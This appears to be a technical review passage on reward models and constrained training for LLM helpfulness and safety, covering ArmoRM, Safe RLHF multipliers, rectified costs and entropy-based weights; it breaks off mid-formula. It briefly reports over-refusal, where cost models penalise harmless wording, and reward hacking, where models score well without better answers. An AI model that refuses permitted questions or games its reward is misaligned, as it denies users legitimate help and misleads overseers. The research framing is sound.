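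### ArmoRM and its gate

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights vary with the prompt. One part of their model, ArmoRM, produces 19 attribute scores, and the other part, a gate, sets each score's weight.

The attribute scores come from ratings instead of comparisons. Wang and colleagues point out that comparisons lose information, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. They combined eight datasets of ratings and rescaled them from 0 to 1. The 19 attributes include correctness, honesty, verbosity and five qualities of computer code. Only one is specifically about safety, and it comes from 30,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe. Some attributes are near-duplicates, such as helpfulness judged by 200 American annotators and helpfulness judged by GPT-4.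 Wang and colleagues kept these separate because the judges followed different instructions.

To predict the ratings, they took a Llama-3 8B reward model from an earlier project, already trained on comparisons, and froze it. The model processes a prompt and response into an internal state of 4,096 numbers. For each attribute, a linear regression finds the combination of those numbers that best predicts the ratings, leaving out responses that have no rating for that attribute. The regression takes little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor. A single pass through the model then gives all 19 scores, whereas Go and colleagues needed a separate grader call for each of their 13.

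The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. It reads the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and always add up to 1. The reward is

R = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × sᵢ(prompt, response),

where gᵢ is the gate's weight for attribute i.

A gate can help when prompts need different weights. In the earlier case of the dangerous cleaning products, the cautious reply wins only if the safety weight is above 0.36. Suppose another user asks how to kill a Python process. A full answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, because the word "kill" wrongly lowers its safety score, while a vague answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. The full answer wins only if the safety weight is below 0.29. No fixed weight gets both cases right, but a gate could use 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.1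 for the second. A gate can therefore partly make up for inaccurate scores, though a better safety score would also fix the second case.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and minimized the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million comparisons from ten datasets. They also multiplied the reward by an adjustable factor that started at 100. Without this factor, a typical difference of, say, 0.02 between two rewards would mean a 50.5% chance of being preferred, compared with 88% when multiplied by 100. Nobody has to label prompts as dangerous, because the gate learns to give safety more weight on prompts about weapons if safety scores predict people's choices better there.

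Llama 2's prompt tags similarly switched between a safety score and a helpfulness score, but the gate can also set weights in between. The gate uses only the prompt, so every response to a given prompt gets the same weights and can't raise its reward by shifting them. But if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer, the safety weight may be too low to penalize it much. Llama 2 partly guarded against this by using the safety score whenever it fell below 0.15.

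### Correcting for length

Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their attribute scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. Annotators and language models both tend to rate longer responses higher, so almost any mixture of the scores would reward length. The gate can't fix this by itself because it can't give verbosity a negative weight. They therefore corrected each score before it reached the gate:

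corrected sᵢ = sᵢ − cᵢ × s_verbosity,

choosing each cᵢ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity over UltraFeedback, a large dataset of responses rated by GPT-4.

Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have equal spreads and an ordinary correlation of 0.6, in which case cᵢ is also 0.6. A long answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.26. A short one with 0.7 and 0.3 drops only to 0.52 and now comes out ahead. (Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, which requires a numerical search for cᵢ, but the idea is the same.)

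The correction goes too far in treating any link between quality and length as a bias. Useful detail also makes answers longer, and people seem to want it. In Go and colleagues' results, "enough detail" had one of the three largest weights with both graders. The correction also holds only on average over one dataset, so the scores may still favor length on other kinds of prompts. It is probably still an improvement, since reward models are known for encouraging padding. But Wang and colleagues used their own judgment about which preferences should count, instead of fitting it.

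### How well such models score

RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, gives a reward model pairs of responses and counts how often it scores the better one higher. These were ArmoRM's results at the time, in percent:

| | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| The plain reward model it started from (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
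| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 reward model (340B) | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

ArmoRM almost matched a model forty times its size. Wang and colleagues credit both the attribute scores and the gate, but their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because they didn't report results for the same 19 scores with equal weights or with a single set of fitted weights for all prompts. The gate's training data may also have helped. It included 80,000 pairs from a dataset on step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning was one of the two categories that improved most.

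The advantage had disappeared by January 2025. Skywork's 8B reward model, trained on comparisons alone, scored 93.3% on RewardBench, while QRM, a multi-attribute model built on top of it, scored 93.1%. High RewardBench scores were also less informative by then. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models for training.

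Newer benchmarks are harder. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop is due to the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most cases have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content when style favors the worse response. Of nearly 40 models, even the best struggled to beat chance in these cases. Models trained only on attribute ratings do especially badly on RM-Bench. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four for *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, and they scored between 50.2% and 57.2%, where guessing scores about 50%.

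### Picking a few rules for each pair

A gate spreads its weight over all the attributes. A more extreme approach is to give most rules no weight at all and change the selection for every comparison. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, did this with a pool of 100 safety rules, which they narrowed down from 400 written by GPT-4. For each pair of responses, they picked five rules and ignored the other 95. The response with the higher average on those five became the preferred one. No human choices go into these weights, which depend on the rule scores and on how relevant each rule is to the prompt. (Another method sets weights from the entropy of each rule's scores.)

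Llama-3 70B graded whether a response followed a rule, broke it, or was unrelated to it. The rule score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Li and colleagues then selected the rules on which the two responses differed most, with a bonus for rules related to the prompt. A privacy rule, for example, can't help decide between two responses that respect privacy equally well.

Scoring two responses on 100 rules takes 200 grader calls. To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained a 3B model on 63,000 pairs to predict which five rules would be selected. They used it to label 1,000 new pairs, and trained Skywork's 8B reward model further on those labels. Its safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.7% to 95.1%, the highest on the leaderboard at the time. Other ways of choosing the rules did worse:

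| How the labels were made | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Five rules with the largest differences | 95.1% |
| All 100 rules, equally weighted | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 picks the better response, without rules | 93.4% |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 picks five rules for each pair | 92.8% |

Using five rules beat using all 100 by 1.2 points, or about nine of the benchmark's 740 safety comparisons. Li and colleagues also used this benchmark to choose the number of rules and the size of the relevance bonus, which makes the lead less convincing. With ten rules, the score was 93.9%, the same as with all 100.

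The new reward model was also more cautious. Compared with Skywork's original, it got 19 more comparisons right out of 136 on questions that a model should refuse. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, it got eight more wrong out of 250. When Li and colleagues relabeled 5,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, the new labels also produced a higher overall safety score than the human ones (93.7% against 91.2%) but lower accuracy on the harmless questions (89.6% against 94.0%). A model trained with such a reward might refuse too many harmless questions.

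Li and colleagues prove that choosing the rules on which two responses differ most gives the most information about which response is better. The proof assumes that a rule is more likely to favor the better response when its scores for the two are further apart, which is close to assuming the conclusion. One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A user asked for replies in the voice of Chandler, the sarcastic character from the sitcom *Friends*. The rules with the largest differences were about not being rude, judgmental or disrespectful. These rules captured the main difference between the replies, but they favored a cheerful reply over the sarcastic one the user had asked for.

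### Biases in the preference data

Fitting weights to predict people's choices also fits them to people's mistakes, such as the preference for confident answers in the study by Sodhi and colleagues. About a third of the comparisons used to train ArmoRM's gate came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than people rated the responses.

A gate arguably has less freedom to learn biases than an ordinary reward model. It can only move weight among attributes that the designers have approved, and it can't reward a response for scoring badly on one of them. For instance, it can't put weight directly on including a US hotline number, because there is no attribute for that. However, the attribute scores can still be biased. If the people who rated helpfulness liked the hotline number, responses that include it will get a higher helpfulness score, whatever weights the gate sets.

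Designers can correct for a bias they know about, as Wang and colleagues did with length. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested ArmoRM with pairs of responses that differed in one superficial feature. Length made almost no difference to the reward, but ArmoRM gave higher rewards for confident wording and heavier formatting, both of which Skywork's model penalized. Nadaf used only two or three pairs for each feature, so this is only weak evidence that the correction worked for length and that other biases remain.

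### Inspecting a gate

Anyone can read a list of 14 weights and notice that something looks wrong, but a gate produces a new list for every prompt. Designers can still print the 19 weights for any prompt, which an ordinary reward model doesn't allow. They could also run thousands of dangerous prompts through the gate and check that safety gets a high weight. But this covers only the prompts they try and doesn't explain why the gate produced those weights.

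Nadaf's study suggests that the rest of ArmoRM is also harder to understand than a model with a single output. For each of four qualities, including helpfulness and safety, Nadaf listed the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the score. The average overlap between these lists was 0.88 in Skywork's model and 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM, where 1 means identical lists. Understanding how ArmoRM scores helpfulness therefore reveals less about how it scores safety than it would in Skywork's model. By default, Nadaf's software replaces the gate with a plain average of the 19 attributes, so these figures probably leave out the part of ArmoRM that changes with the prompt.

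A single output doesn't make a reward model transparent either. Nadaf swapped parts of the network's activity between a better and a worse response in two models. In both, the parts that seemed to contribute most were not the ones that mattered most. Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each quality.

### Scarce attribute ratings

Attribute ratings are harder to collect than comparisons. People take a long time to produce good ones, and Zhang and colleagues regard ratings from language models as plentiful but often poor. HelpSteer2, a well-regarded human dataset, has only about 20,000 rated responses. A 7B model that Zhang and colleagues trained on those ratings alone scored 66.0% on RewardBench and 54.3% on its safety questions.

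Adding weak attribute scores can also make a good reward worse. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of prompts and used them on another. Combining an ordinary reward model with a separate attribute model worked better than two existing defenses against reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. But the combination did worse than the ordinary reward model at picking the best of many responses.

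They train both kinds of score together. A single network outputs a preference score, trained on comparisons, and a set of attribute scores, trained on ratings, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. The comparisons and ratings don't have to cover the same prompts. With 40,000 comparisons added, the 7B model's attribute scores improved from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench. In a 2B model, the preference score improved from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench when HelpSteer2's ratings were added to the training. The joint models also held up better on unfamiliar prompts, though the judge in those tests was another reward model, not a person.

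Zhang and colleagues then added a gate like ArmoRM's to an 8B version. It averaged 90.4% over RewardBench's four main categories, the same as ArmoRM. It used 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used 585,000, and its gate used 80,000 comparisons instead of a million. It probably needed less data partly because it started from a newer Llama model and used a newer set of comparisons.

The most relevant result for safety training is that the 7B model's safety score rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. HelpSteer2 rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not safety, so the model must have learned about safety mainly from the comparisons. Fitted weights did not contribute to the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the attribute scores in that test.

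## Setting a limit on harm and letting training find the weight

The main argument for having people choose a limit on harm, and letting training find the weight that keeps the model within it, is that a limit is easier to discuss than a weight. Few people could defend a safety weight of 0.6 rather than 0.5 as the right balance between helpfulness and harm. But people can say whether a limit of 1% harmful responses is too high, and testers can check whether a model meets it.

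A limit also keeps its meaning when other parts of the reward change. If a new reward model doubles all its helpfulness scores, nobody has to refit the safety weight, because it rises during training until the model is back within the limit. The balance doesn't depend on how annotators weighed safety against helpfulness, because their choices only train the two scores.

Most work of this kind builds on the Safe RLHF method of Dai and colleagues.

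### A cost model with a zero line

Annotators for Safe RLHF first label each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime. The annotators then compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Judging the two separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

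The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The safety data train a cost model, which gives each response a cost C that is higher for more harmful responses. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two penalize the model for giving an unsafe response a cost below zero or a safe one a cost above zero.

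Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the safe response now has a cost of 1, which is above zero, and the total rises to 1.38. The two extra terms therefore make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. An ordinary reward model has no such boundary, so a limit of zero would be arbitrary without these terms. In the three rounds of the experiment, the cost models put 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses on the correct side of zero.

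### How the weight moves

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Training should find the model with the highest average reward, J_R, among those whose average cost is at or below a threshold. If J_C is the average cost minus the threshold, the problem becomes

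min over models, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ J_C].

If a model is over the threshold, J_C is positive and a large enough λ can make the expression arbitrarily large, so that model can't minimize it. If the model is under the threshold, J_C is negative, the maximizing λ is zero, and only the reward counts.

In practice, training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier λ, using a moving average of recent costs:

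ln λ′ = ln λ + α λ J_C,

where α is a learning rate. Take λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost of −1. With a threshold of −3, J_C is 2, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08 and λ rises to about 1.08. With a threshold of 0, J_C is −1 and λ falls to about 0.96. The same model is too harmful under the first threshold and more cautious than necessary under the second.

The logarithm keeps λ above zero, and the λ on the right-hand side makes a small multiplier slow to change. With J_C held at 2, λ needs about 13 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but more than 100 from 0.1 to 1. So if λ falls very low during a safe stretch, it will rise slowly if harmful responses return.

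The language model's update weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 each gets half the weight, and at λ = 2.5 the cost gets 71%. Because the weights add to one, a large multiplier λ shifts the balance toward the cost without making the updates larger.

### The final weight as a price

Suppose that the best average reward a model can reach at an average cost of c is 4 − (c − 2)²/4. With no limit, training would end at a cost of 2 and a reward of 4. Lower thresholds give these results:

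| Threshold | Best reward | Reward lost if the threshold drops by another 0.1 | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 |
| −3 | −2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The final λ equals the slope of the curve, here (2 − c)/2, which is the reward given up per unit of extra safety. If λ were lower, the model could gain more reward from a little extra harm than it lost through the penalty, so its average cost would go over the threshold and λ would rise. If λ were higher, the reverse would happen.

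Choosing the threshold therefore chooses the weight indirectly. A designer who sets a threshold of −3 has accepted, perhaps without knowing it, that one more unit of safety is worth 2.5 units of reward. A fixed weight of 2.5 would have led to the same model. This somewhat weakens the argument for limits, since a limit still implies an exchange rate between safety and reward. But the designer can look at λ after training, and might relax the limit if λ turns out to be 50. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call λ a shadow price, the economists' term for how much of the objective is lost when a limit is tightened slightly.

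The proof of equivalence assumes that training can produce any distribution of responses and that at least one possible model is strictly below the threshold. Real training can violate either assumption. If no model can reach the threshold, λ keeps rising. Or suppose training can find only three models, with average costs of 2, 0 and −2 and rewards of 4, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 0, the second model is the best one allowed, but no value of λ selects it. The first model has the highest total when λ is below 0.75, and the third does when λ is above 0.75, so λ would keep crossing 0.75 and training would switch between those two models.

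A run can also end before λ has settled. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured an average cost of −12.50 for a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Dai and colleagues had used thresholds of 0 and −3. In theory, λ should be near zero for a model that far below the limit, so training should not sacrifice any helpfulness, yet the model's average reward was 0.71 lower than the original Alpaca's. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, which may explain part of this. But the result suggests that the threshold determined where training ended much less precisely than the theory implies.

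The exchange rate between reward and cost is also hard to infer from a real training run. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) relabeled pairs of responses according to reward minus λ times cost and trained Llama-2-7B on the new labels, without reinforcement learning. With λ = 0.4, the average reward was 4.26 and the average cost was −0.58, just within the limit of 0. With λ = 1, the reward was 2.90 and the cost was −9.47. Raising λ from 0.4 to 1 therefore lowered reward by only about 0.15 points for each point of cost removed, although the theory puts the rate between 0.4 and 1. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the theoretical rate includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which these averages leave out. But λ = 1 doesn't mean that each point of safety gained took away a point of helpfulness.

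### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they generated three to six responses per prompt, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model with the moving multiplier.

By the end, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. They also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

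| | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 points to winning about 89%. The model therefore became much better on both measures, which would be very unlikely if the method had only made it refuse more.

These results don't show how much the moving weight contributed. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training data, and Dai and colleagues say this helped make the model safer. Separate labels also helped, since a model they trained on first-round responses with one overall preference per pair became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model did.

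Safe RLHF's comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the moving weight. The reward in that comparison was helpfulness minus ν times cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 judged how often each resulting model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their improvements were smaller than Safe RLHF's.

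This supports the practical case for a moving weight, since a designer who had guessed 5 or 0.5 would have got a worse model. The weaker results at 1 and 2 are harder to explain, because in theory each fixed weight should give the best possible reward at some level of harm. Those two models might have been more or less cautious than the Safe RLHF model, but they should not have been worse overall. Changing the weight during training may make good models easier to find. The difference may also come from chance variation between runs, or from GPT-4 judging quality differently from the reward and cost models. The search was also coarse, with only seven values and none between 2 and 5.

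### When a safe average hides harmful responses

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a threshold of 0, but the second response is unsafe. Making a refusal more cautious would lower the average further without helping the person who received the unsafe response.

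The model that Liu and colleagues considered the best under their limit had an average cost of −0.58, but the spread around that average was 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, nearly half of the model's responses would be on the harmful side of zero.

Peng and colleagues' solution, rectified policy optimization, replaces the cost with max(C, 0). In their example, the two responses then count as 0 and 5, and the average is 2.5, which is over the limit. Responses that are already safe are trained only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also receive a penalty. These are their results:

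| | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with rectified costs | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with rectified costs | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

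On Alpaca-7B, the two methods have similar average costs, but Safe RLHF leaves more than twice as many responses over the limit (9.4% against 3.9%). Rectified costs also lead by more than 20 points in GPT-4's verdicts, which cover mostly different prompts. Those verdicts are better evidence than the cost model's, because training used the same cost model. Average reward didn't fall with either starting model, so the extra safety doesn't seem to come from refusing everything.

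However, the comparison changes two things at once. In Safe RLHF the multiplier can fall again, but in Peng and colleagues' method it can only rise, up to a maximum that they set. Almost any batch will contain at least one response with a positive cost, so in a long training run the multiplier will probably end up at the maximum, which means the designers have chosen the final weight by hand. Peng and colleagues could also have kept Safe RLHF and lowered its threshold, which would have moved the whole range of costs down and probably made some of the remaining unsafe responses safe.

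A second problem with averages is that training only estimates them from samples, so a model can fall just under the limit on one batch of prompts and be slightly over it in general. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a safety margin to the average cost during training, and the margin is larger when costs vary more. They then test the model on held-out prompts and accept it only if they can be confident that its true average is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure reports that it found no solution.

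Suppose a model has an average cost of −0.2 on 4,000 held-out prompts, with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% upper bound on its true average is −0.2 + 1.28 × 10/√4000, or about 0.003. The model narrowly fails a threshold of 0, even though its measured average is below zero. A model with an average of −0.5 and the same standard deviation would pass.

In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that was over the limit. A method that really failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of doing this. But every model passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches a model that is over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues then tried five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed those of −9 and −12, while their method met all five.

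The guarantee covers only the average, so a model that passes can still give some very harmful responses. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which is unlikely once people start trying to get around the safeguards. In this work, the cost model's loss also leaves out the two label terms, so nothing ties a cost of zero to what annotators consider safe, and the limit's meaning is unclear even if the statistics are sound.

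### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but give up the moving multiplier. They object that it makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over the whole run, not for the model that comes out at the end. They maximize

J_R − λ max(J_C, 0)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only while the average cost is over the threshold, so a model gains nothing by being safer than the limit requires.

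In the earlier example with a threshold of 0, lowering the average cost at the threshold reduced the reward at a rate of 1 per unit of cost. An ordinary fixed weight of 1.5 would lower the average cost to −1 and the reward from 3 to 1.75. With Pandit and colleagues' penalty, any λ above 1, including 1.5, gives a cost of exactly 0 and a reward of 3. The designer can therefore choose a λ that is certainly above this rate without knowing the rate itself.

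Pandit and colleagues prove a more cautious version of this. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a λ of 100 guarantees that the best model under their objective exceeds the limit by at most 0.1, and that its reward is at least as high as that of the best model within the limit. A very large λ can make training difficult, so they tried several values and used a moderate one. Overestimating λ does less damage than overestimating an ordinary weight, but they still had to search for a value, which the multiplier was supposed to make unnecessary.

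Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to get around its safeguards. They preferred the new model 602 times to 503 on helpfulness and 677 times to 455 on harmlessness; the rest were ties. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the penalty, because the researchers also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels.

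The new cost model may well explain most of the improvement. On 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, the old cost model rated only 94 as safe. The new one rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The old model even flagged advice to call a locksmith. By contrast, in the study by Peng and colleagues, a Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, so much probably depends on the prompts. But if a cost model reacts to words like "lockpick", the multiplier will rise in response to harm that isn't there, and the limit will produce over-refusal.

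Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons in the cost model's training data. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels, because five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. That doesn't match the loss Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison comes with two label terms. A narrow set of training prompts seems a likelier explanation, since Pandit and colleagues deliberately included harmless responses with alarming words in their data.

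### Several limits, and GRPO

A training run can have more than one limit, each with its own multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used this to prevent over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a score after it has stopped tracking quality. For example, a score for detail might be a good guide up to 0.7, while most responses that score 0.9 are padded. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as setting a threshold on each component of the reward and adjusting the weights during training. The detail score could then lose its influence at around 0.7 while the other scores continued to improve.

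Girgis and colleagues study what happens to multipliers under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost before dividing. The alternative is to normalize each separately and then combine them.

Suppose that within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 2, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The effective weights on the normalized scores are then:

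| | λ = 1: reward | λ = 1: cost | λ = 4: reward | λ = 4: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine first | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Normalize separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If training combines the scores first, quadrupling λ only triples the effective weight on cost, and it also lowers the weight on reward. With several limits, raising the multiplier for one kind of harm would weaken the penalties for all the others. Separate normalization avoids this. (Girgis and colleagues also make the weights add up to one, so some competition between them remains.)

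The disadvantage is that λ now measures standard deviations of reward per standard deviation of cost, rather than points per point, and the size of a standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. With a yes/no cost and a group of 16 responses, a single harmful response is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average cost. If eight are harmful, each is only one standard deviation above it, so a rare violation gets almost four times the penalty of a common one. If all 16 are harmful, their costs are identical and have no influence on the update, however large λ is.

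Girgis and colleagues use yes/no costs throughout, so their thresholds are rates. In one experiment, software moving through a grid had to step on lava in at most 1% of cases and let its battery run low in at most 1%. Limits like these are much easier to discuss than an average cost of −3. With separate normalization, the trained systems kept to the limits better in the grid, in a driving simulation and on mathematics problems, and they performed the task as well or better. None of these experiments involved harmful answers from a chatbot.

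*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms that have to complete a task without hitting obstacles, using an AI video model to predict collisions. The trained system completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best alternative. When the obstacles were in unfamiliar positions, its lead shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% to 49.50%).

Tests on a single task suggest that the moving multiplier had little to do with this. With a starting value of 0.3, letting the multiplier change gave 48% safe completions, and keeping it fixed gave 46%. The starting value mattered far more:

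| Starting multiplier | Safe completions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

This happens because each update adds only 0.05 times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold of 0.2. If the average cost were 0.3, the multiplier would need 80 updates to go from 0.2 to 0.6, and the training runs had only 20 to 100 updates. In a run that short, the starting value is almost a hand-set weight, and the researchers chose a starting value of 0.2 after seeing these results. Longer runs or faster updates should reduce the problem, though a multiplier that changes too quickly can overshoot.

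### Choosing the weight after training

The 2026 method of Chittepu and colleagues, called LARA, applies the limit without training the language model at all. The simplest version generates several responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest value of r − λc, where r is its reward and c its cost. Suppose the three candidates are:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.6 | Total, λ = 2 |
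|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | −2 |
| Cautious answer | 2.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −6 | −1 | 2.6 | 11 |

The full answer wins with no penalty, the cautious one wins at 0.6, and at 2 the refusal wins.

LARA finds λ using sample responses to a small set of prompts. In the idealized version of the problem, the average cost never increases as λ rises, so a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible values can find the λ at which the cost meets the limit. If the designers change the limit, they only need to repeat this search, whereas Safe RLHF would need another training run. But the system has to generate several responses to every question.

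For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. As the theory predicts, lower values exceeded the harm limit, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. LARA offered the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF was better overall. Choosing among a model's existing responses can't help much if none of them is both safe and useful.

These results depend on the judge. Chittepu and colleagues mostly used reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its ratings hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers note that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models) and conclude that it was mostly rating overall quality. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason for caution about Dai and colleagues' comparison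 with fixed weights, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

But a less favorable explanation is that the models LARA used to choose responses may share mistakes with the models that scored the results, because both learned from the same kind of data. Raising λ could then lower the measured cost without making the responses noticeably safer to people. LARA's cost model also learned from comparisons alone, so its threshold has the same unclear zero point as the one in the 2025 study. Human ratings of responses at the three values of λ would most directly show whether the limit made a difference that people care about.

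## Whether fitted weights beat fixed ones

Fixed weights have some practical advantages. Anyone can reproduce them from a short list of numbers. They need no ranked examples or human comparisons, so they can't overfit to them. If a model's behavior changes between two training runs, the team knows the weights weren't the cause.

Whether fitted weights beat fixed ones depends partly on how people choose the fixed ones. A designer who tries several sets of weights and keeps the set with the best benchmark score is also fitting the weights to the benchmark, but more slowly than an optimizer would. Equal weights avoid this, but they make each topic's total weight depend on how the designers divided their policy into rules. If three overlapping rules cover tone and one covers privacy, tone gets three times as much weight as privacy, although nobody decided that it should.

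Few experiments directly test how much harm roughly chosen weights do. Dai and colleagues compared seven fixed weights with Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF's weight changes during training, so their comparison doesn't cover weights fitted beforehand.

### A formula that needs no preference data

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates weights from the rule scores alone, without using anyone's preferences. The paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, and its preprint, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. Li also led the earlier work on picking five rules for each pair of responses.

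The formula uses entropy, which measures how evenly a rule's scores spread over the possible values:

H = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where p(z) is the share of responses that get the score z. If a grader gives 0.9 to 90% of responses and 0.2 to the rest, the entropy is 0.33. If it uses ten different scores equally often, the entropy is 2.30. Li and colleagues think that evenly spread scores are a sign that the grader is more or less guessing.

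To check this, the researchers selected ten safety rules with GPT-4's help. Llama-3 70B then scored both responses in about 70,000 pairs from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its scores and how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Rules with higher entropy predicted preferences less accurately, with a correlation between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on both together. The correlation was still −0.89 with twenty rules and a smaller grader.

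The weight of rule k is

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ),

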